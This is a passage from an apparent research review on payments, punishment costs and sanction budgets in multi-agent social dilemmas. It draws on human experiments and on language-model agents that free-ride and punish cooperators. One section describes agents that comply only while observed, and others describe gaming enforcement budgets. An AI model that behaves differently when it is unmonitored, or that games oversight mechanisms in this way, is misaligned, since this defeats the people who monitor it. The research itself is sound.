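*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) learns incentives from examples. It ranks records of group behaviour by how well the group withstood disruption, then infers rewards that would encourage the better behaviour. It reports fewer collapses, but assumes that the agents can see the full state of their world. Learned payment rules can also be hard to check. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) notes that researchers often judge such rules by performance, while the principles behind them remain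 hard to interpret. The researchers who studied the Cleanup payer, for example, found its lapse only because they tested it with scripted partners.

### Holding out for a higher payment

The smallest effective payment is also the easiest for a target to hold out against. With a payment of 1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma, a target gains only 0.01 a round by cooperating, so it loses just 1 point by refusing for 100 rounds. If the payer then raises its offer by 0.5, the target recovers that loss in two rounds. If the payer had offered 1.50 from the start, the target would have lost 50 points by refusing for as long and needed 100 rounds to recover them.

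The planner of Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor rewards cooperation when cooperation is rare, so a target might be able to defect until the rewards returned, though it would risk fines in the meantime. No one has tested this in either scheme. The learners in both adjust to the payments they receive without considering how their behaviour will change later offers, and Yang and colleagues' agents can't refuse a payment. The new agents that Ivanov and colleagues trained also took the payment policy as given. Their payer calculated its offers from the agents' own estimates of what each action was worth, so a strategic agent would have reason to exaggerate what it gave up by complying.

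*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) assumes strategic agents. Its payer wants truthful reports but starts out knowing nothing about the agents' beliefs. It allows for a wide range of possible beliefs at first and reduces payments as it learns more, while keeping honesty worthwhile with high probability. Its total loss compared with an ideal payer grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks. A payer that rewards conduct instead of reports would need a similar guarantee that refusing now can't raise later offers. It could commit to a price in advance, but then it couldn't correct a price that was too low. A limit on total spending would at least cap what a target could gain by holding out.

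Agents that pay one another can also be strategic about what they offer. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests language-model agents in social dilemmas, cites a 2005 result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie that payments players commit to unilaterally will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' proof, which covers agents that adjust free payments one learning step at a time, but it suggests that the proof may not extend to agents that consider the whole game when choosing offers. In *CoopEval*, the agents instead propose contracts and choose one by approval voting.

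### Complying only while observed

Payers in both schemes see every relevant action. If a payer saw only half of them, at random, it would have to pay just over 2, instead of just over 1, for each cooperative act it saw. It would make half as many payments, so its average spending would stay the same. The larger payment works only if targets can't tell when the payer is watching. A target that can tell will cooperate when observed and defect otherwise, and no payment for observed acts will change that.

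Monitoring errors raise the payment needed for cooperation, just as they raise the penalty needed for deterrence. If a monitor credits 90% of cooperative acts but also 10% of defections, the payment has to exceed 1/(0.9 − 0.1) = 1.25. With full cooperation, the payer would spend at least 2.25 a round, compared with 2 if the monitor made no errors. These figures are calculated from the incentives, as neither scheme's experiments included hidden actions. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor list hidden actions as future work.

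### Paying for acts that would have happened anyway

Suppose 90 of 100 agents would keep a rule without being paid. Paying all 100 agents 1.01 each costs 101 and changes the behaviour of only ten, so each additional act of compliance costs 10.1.

The 2018 planner stopped rewarding cooperation once it was common. In the Escape Room game, agents that could pay their partner sometimes gave nothing when the partner was already inclined to pull the lever. These results suggest that a learned payer can cut unnecessary payments, at least when its targets don't anticipate the cuts. Nobody tested whether targets would pretend to need payment.

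If the payer rewards only former violators, an agent that has always complied has a reason to start violating so that it qualifies. A designer could withhold payments from randomly chosen agents and see whether they still comply. But an agent that recognised the trial could defect until it ended, to convince the payer that it complies only when paid.

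## Punishment costs and budgets: from human groups to language-model agents

A designer who relies on punishment instead of paying every target to comply can limit that punishment by charging the enforcer for each sanction or by setting a budget that caps the total amount of sanctions. Researchers have used both methods with people, and language-model agents have now played similar games. In the public goods games below, players see exactly what everyone contributed, so monitoring errors can't explain whom they punish.

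### What people pay to punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2000) had 112 students play a public goods game in groups of four, for ten periods with punishment and ten without. Nobody received a bounty for punishing, so anyone who punished lost money.

After seeing the contributions, each player could give each of the others up to ten punishment points. Each point took 10% of what the target had earned that period, and targets could not lose more than they had earned. One point cost the punisher 1 token, two cost 2, three cost 4, five cost 9 and ten cost 30.

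This design makes it cheap for a group to act together and expensive for one player to pursue a grudge. Suppose three players contribute all 20 of their tokens and the fourth contributes none. The free-rider earns 44 tokens, compared with 32 if it had contributed too. Three points would cut its income to 30.8, so the others could make free-riding unprofitable for 1 token each. A single player who wanted to take everything the free-rider had would pay 30 tokens, while three players sharing the job would pay 14 between them. (These calculations are this reference's own, as are all those below that use the berry game's payoffs or an invented budget.)

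Punishment had a large effect on contributions, especially in groups that stayed together:

| Groups | Average contribution, no punishment | Average contribution, punishment | Final period, no punishment | Final period, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every period | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the first period, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. Fixed groups with punishment were earning more than those without it by the fourth period, and reshuffled groups by the ninth. By the end, punishment had raised earnings by about 20% in fixed groups and 10% in reshuffled ones.

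Free-riders received most of the punishment. In fixed groups, players who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points, more than twice the number needed to make free-riding unprofitable in the example above. When members of fixed groups were punished for giving less than the full amount, they gave more in the next period in 89% of cases, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

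Players punished even when they could not gain from it later. In an extra test, Fehr and Gächter made sure that no two players met twice, and people still punished free-riders, including in the last period. The researchers think anger was the motive. They asked other students to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 tokens. The students rated their anger at 5.7 out of 7 if the rest of the group had given between 14 and 18 tokens, but at 3.8 if the rest had given between 3 and 7. This motive is close to what Macé and colleagues call vengefulness, and in this game it helped the group.

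### When people punish the cooperative

Some players also punished people who had contributed more than average. Fehr and Gächter's questionnaire suggested five possible reasons:

- Some players made mistakes, which could only show up as extra punishment because the game had no way to reward anyone.
- Very high contributors thought that even above-average contributions were too low.
- Some players wanted to finish ahead of the others.
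- Free-riders expected cooperators to punish them, and hit back in the same period.
- Players who had been punished earlier blamed the cooperators and took revenge on whoever was cooperating now, since they couldn't tell who had punished them.

A violation label would remove the bounty for all of these sanctions, but these people punished without one. Charging more for each sanction would discourage both them and the people who punished free-riders.

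In 2008, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter studied the punishment of cooperators in 16 cities, using fixed groups of four over ten rounds. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft that uses some of their data, notes that punishment of cooperators varied between societies and can cancel out the disciplining effect of sanctions. Teo's human benchmark also draws on a 2002 paper by Fehr and Gächter. In those benchmark results, punishment raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens, a large gain, but a designer can't assume that every group will use the same punishing action so well.

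The outcome also depends on how much harm punishment does relative to its cost, a ratio that Nikiforakis and Normann examined in 2008. Ambrus and Greiner's stronger punishment doubled this ratio but also removed the limit on what a target could lose, so their results don't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Language models that prefer to reward

*Corrupted by Reasoning* tested language models in a game where each agent chose, every round, between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Seven copies of the same model played for 15 rounds. In the group with sanctions, each agent had a 20-token allowance to spend on rewards, which gave the recipient 1 token each, or punishments, which took away 3 tokens each. It kept whatever it didn't spend. If nobody used sanctions, an agent earned 52 tokens a round when everyone contributed fully and 40 when nobody contributed.

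The researchers ran the games in early 2025, so newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested. They compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with a similar design.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choice of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
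|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 92.9% (final periods) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The ordinary models cooperated more than the reasoning models, several of which often free-rode. All the models gave more rewards than punishments, while people did the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether the models understood deterrence or just preferred friendly interactions.

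The costs of punishment given here are this reference's own estimates, based on the agents' earnings. Llama agents should have earned 51.2 tokens each per round from their contributions, but they earned 46.8. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment must account for the missing 4.4. For o3-mini at medium effort, cooperation added 6.6 tokens to the 40 each agent would have earned without it, and punishment used up 5.2 of those 6.6. GPT-4o agents almost never punished and earned slightly more than Llama agents, although they contributed 5 tokens less. Each model had only five runs, and earnings varied a lot between them, so the order of GPT-4o and Llama could easily change.

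The more cooperative models also gave moral reasons in 35% of their explanations for rewards and punishments, but in only 1% of their explanations for contributions. These explanations may not reveal what caused the choices, and the models rewarded more often than they punished. Still, a tester looking for vengefulness could check whether models keep giving moral reasons for punishment when it can no longer change anyone's behaviour.

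### Punishment that brought no gain

Teo used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in a game based on that of Herrmann and colleagues. An agent could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the others, paying 1 token per point to take 3 tokens from the target. Model size is the number of parameters, in billions (B). The last column gives the slope of a line relating the punishment an agent received to its contribution. A positive slope means that agents who contributed more were punished more.

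| Model size | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, punishment | Targeting slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

Contributions were lower with punishment at every model size. Models at three of the four intermediate sizes punished high contributors more, while the largest model tended to punish low contributors.

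Punishing the wrong agents can't be the whole explanation, because contributions also fell slightly with the 32B model and by more than 2 tokens with the 3B model, whose punishment was unrelated to contributions. These agents also had less to gain from punishment than people do, because human contributions collapse without it, while these models kept contributing between 8 and 16 tokens to the end. Teo found that they hardly adjusted their play from round to round, so they could learn little from being punished.

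Revenge doesn't seem to explain the punishment of high contributors, because receiving punishment in one round was almost unrelated to punishing in the next. Teo suggests that the models single out the most conspicuous contributor from the start. The first-round slopes support this at 1.5B (1.41) and 14B (1.04), but the first-round slope at 7B was −0.54, so that model began by punishing low contributors.

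Teo also renamed the sanction without changing its effects. The results in the table match those for the word "deduction". Calling the sanction a "fee" raised final contributions at 7B to 16.03, slightly above the 15.56 without punishment, so the finding that punishment never helps depends a little on wording. Teo considers the targeting pattern unsettled because it changed with both wording and model size. The program that read the agents' answers recorded any it couldn't interpret as zero punishment, so the agents may have punished more than the data show.

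### A market with sanctions for sale

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) describes a simulated market of 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one of three goods, needed the other two, and could cheat by taking a partner's goods without delivering its own. The researchers told the agents to care only about their own gain. In one of eight conditions, an agent could anonymously give up 1 unit of its own score to take 3 from any agent, whether or not the target had cheated. The program announced each sanction publicly.

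This condition came last. Over 200 rounds, as the researchers added more and more agents programmed to cheat, honest agents averaged 685 points with sanctions and 1,209 with communication alone. Ng and Shen attribute this to agents leaving punishment to others. But if the agents had only declined to punish, they should have earned about as much as agents that couldn't punish. The agents with sanctions were already well behind in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats arrived, with 189 points compared with 318.

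Overuse of sanctions would explain the gap better. Each unit spent on them destroys 4 points in total, so if each agent spent only about 0.65 units a round, that would produce the early gap of 129 points per agent (this reference's own calculation). The agents may also have traded less to avoid sanctions. With one run per condition, even a gap this large could be partly due to chance.

Another condition in the same market was closer to a conditional bounty. A victim could pay 1 point to file a complaint, which an adjudicator checked against a public record of trades. If the adjudicator upheld it, the offender lost 5 points and the victim received 3. If the adjudicator rejected it, the victim paid another 2. The victim therefore gained 2 points overall or lost 3, so filing broke even on average if the complaint had a 60% chance of being upheld. Honest agents averaged 852 points, more than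 with open sanctions but far less than with communication alone. Ng and Shen think the fee and the risk of a fine discouraged complaints.

The automatic penalties adapted from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did better, at 1,288. The best result, 1,556, came from a mediator that carried out trades for both sides so that neither could cheat. If a designer can prevent a violation this directly, there may be little reason to pay anyone to punish it.

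### Why a price deters the wrong enforcers

Charging for each sanction can stop useful punishment while leaving some harmful punishment in place, because it first deters the enforcers with the weakest motives, who may not be the most malicious. If the designer of the berry game raised the cost of a sanction from 20 points to 36, one more than the bounty, an enforcer interested only in points would stop punishing offenders. But a spiteful agent that valued each point its target lost at 1.1 of its own would still gain by sanctioning an innocent agent, because it would value the target's 35-point loss at 38.5 points.

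A fine for wrongful sanctions avoids this problem because it applies only to enforcers that punish targets labelled innocent. But it requires a trustworthy label. A flat price or a budget works without one, so either is a useful backup when the label might be wrong.

A budget limits the harm an enforcer can do, whatever its motive. If each sanction takes *d* from its target and the enforcer may impose *B* sanctions in a period, the total harm is at most *Bd*. But a spiteful enforcer can still spend its whole budget on innocent agents, and a group can spend all its budgets on one victim. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, six agents could together have taken 360 tokens from the seventh in one round, about seven times what that agent would have earned under full cooperation.

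Preventing that requires a separate cap on each target's losses. Fehr and Gächter's experiment had one, because a player could lose no more than one period's income however many others punished them. But such a cap also limits deterrence. If an offender gains more from a serious violation than the cap allows it to lose, punishment won't deter it even if every enforcer joins in.

### Turning a budget into a training signal

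Enforcers that learn from reward need some way to learn a budget too. The standard method in constrained reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty *λ* from the reward for every sanction and adjust it as training proceeds. If an enforcer imposes *N* sanctions in an episode and its budget is *B*, the update is

*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + η(*N* − *B*)),

where η sets the size of the step. The penalty rises when the enforcer overspends and falls when it underspends, but never drops below zero. Meanwhile, the enforcer learns to maximise its reward after the penalty.

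In effect, the training algorithm turns the budget into a price and searches for the right one. With a net gain *g* for a correct sanction and a net loss *l* for a wrongful one, the enforcer's break-even probability becomes

*p* > (*l* + *λ*) / (*g* + *l*).

A penalty of 5 therefore has the same effect as raising the sanction cost by 5.

However, *λ* changes with the number of offenders. When there are many, enforcers run over budget, so the penalty rises and they learn to act only on the clearest cases. The penalty falls to zero when there are few offenders and enforcers stay within budget, which returns the threshold to 57%. Innocent agents therefore have the least protection when nearly everyone is complying, which is also when a flag is most likely to be false, as the noisy-monitoring example showed.

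This method keeps an enforcer within its budget only on average. Suppose the budget is 10 sanctions an episode, 30 obviously guilty targets are always available, the net bounty is 15 and η is 0.1. The enforcer punishes all 30, so the penalty rises by 2 an episode and reaches 16 after eight episodes. A correct sanction now loses the enforcer 1 point. If it adapts at once, it stops punishing. The penalty then falls by 1 an episode until it reaches 14, when a correct sanction earns the enforcer a point again and it goes back to 30 sanctions. It then alternates between one episode with 30 sanctions and two with none, an average of exactly 10. Real learners would adapt more gradually, but targets could still learn to offend during periods with few sanctions.

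The game itself has to disable the sanction once the enforcer has used up its budget to enforce a hard limit. The enforcer should also see how much of its budget is left. Otherwise it can't learn to save sanctions for clear cases, because the same action will sometimes work and sometimes fail for no visible reason.

A designer with reliable labels could instead apply the budget only to wrongful sanctions. The penalty would then act like the fine *f*, and the algorithm would find its size. But if the enforcer could influence the labels, it could keep its wrongful sanctions from being counted, and the penalty would never rise.

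### How agents could get around a budget

Enforcers have a reason to use up a budget that expires. Early in a period, an enforcer that punishes a doubtful target may have nothing left for a clear offender later. In the last few steps that risk disappears, so the enforcer gains by punishing anyone above the ordinary 57% threshold, and a spiteful one can spend whatever remains on innocent agents. An enforcer can also punish just before the reset and again just after it. With 20 tokens a round, that would let one agent take 120 tokens from another.

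Counting sanctions over a moving window, such as the last 100 steps, would prevent this double strike. Letting enforcers keep what they don't spend, as *Corrupted by Reasoning* did, removes the reason to use up the budget at the end. But it also discourages useful sanctions, because each one uses tokens the enforcer could have kept.

If unused sanctions carry over to later periods, an enforcer can save them for a rival. At 20 tokens a round, ten quiet rounds would leave it with 200, enough to take 600 from the rival. An enforcer can also be biased when everyone it punishes is guilty. If it has 10 sanctions and sees 20 offenders, half of which compete with it for food, it can punish only its competitors, and every sanction will pass the check on the label. Auditors would notice the bias only if they also looked at the offenders it left alone. Assigning cases at random would help, as would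 letting sanctions carry over for only a short time.

Targets can exploit a budget too, by waiting until enforcers have used it up. Fehr and Gächter's players gave significantly less as soon as the researchers removed punishment, before seeing what others would do. Cooperation among simulated agents that follow fixed rules also depends on continued enforcement. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), ten such agents shared a renewable resource and copied the behaviour of successful neighbours. Cooperation declined rapidly when the researchers switched punishment off at step 15.

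Language models may differ in how well they can time an offence. Teo's models didn't cut their contributions in the final round, and the largest didn't do so even when told that the round was the last. But Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models did defect at the end of a game. Such models could probably also tell when enforcers had no budget left for punishment.

Hiding the remaining budget makes waiting less useful. In the berry game, eating a harmless taboo berry gains an agent 4 points and a sanction takes 35. Suppose enforcers can impose 10 sanctions an episode and spread them at random over *n* offences. Offending loses points on average as long as

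35 × 10/*n* > 4,

which holds for up to 87 offences. If agents could see the budget, the eleventh offence would already be safe. Even a hidden budget can fail, though, because if everyone expects 100 offences, each agent gains by joining in. A designer could keep some sanctions in reserve for such a surge, or let the budget grow with the number of verified violations. In the second case enforcers could earn a larger budget by provoking offences.

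Offenders might also send decoys to use up the budget. Each decoy would gain 4 points and lose 35, so a group would lose 310 points by exhausting 10 sanctions and need 78 unpunished berries to recover them. Decoys make more sense when the later offence is worth far more than the decoy offences, which is a reason to keep separate budgets for minor and serious violations.

### What the experiments have varied

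*Corrupted by Reasoning* comes closest to testing the cost of punishment with language models. In additional runs, it either tripled the cost of punishing or cut the punishment's effect from 3 tokens to 1. Llama's average contribution stayed between 18.5 and 18.8 tokens. o1-mini's fell from 5.4 to 3.3 when punishment cost more and rose to 6.1 when punishment was weaker. Each change was tested in only one run, and o1-mini's contributions varied widely in the main experiment, so neither difference is good evidence of an effect. Llama agents rarely punished anyway, so raising the cost could not reduce their punishment by much.

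The same tests also gave agents 10 or 40 tokens to contribute instead of 20. If the sanctioning allowance stayed at 20, its size relative to those tokens changed too. o1-mini contributed 27% of its tokens when it had 20, 50% when it had 10, and 15% when it had 40. A relatively larger sanctioning budget might have raised contributions, but an agent with fewer tokens also gains less by free-riding.

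Gupta and colleagues varied how much punishment harmed its target, running each setting 100 times with their rule-based agents. Harsher penalties generally helped groups survive longer when the resource grew back at a moderate rate, though the effect did not increase steadily with the penalty. In their language-model experiments, they tested removing imitation and group voting but did not vary the cost to punishers.

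None of these experiments changed a budget while holding the price fixed, and none paid a bounty for punishing verified offenders under a budget, so they can't show whether a cap reduces wrongful sanctions in particular or all sanctions alike. Researchers could test this in the berry game by training groups under several combinations of price and cap, with a small rate of false marks so that enforcers had doubtful cases to decide. They would need to record the total number of sanctions, who received each one, and how long remained before the budget reset. A rise in sanctions just before each reset, or in offences after the budget ran out, would show that agents had learned to exploit the budget.
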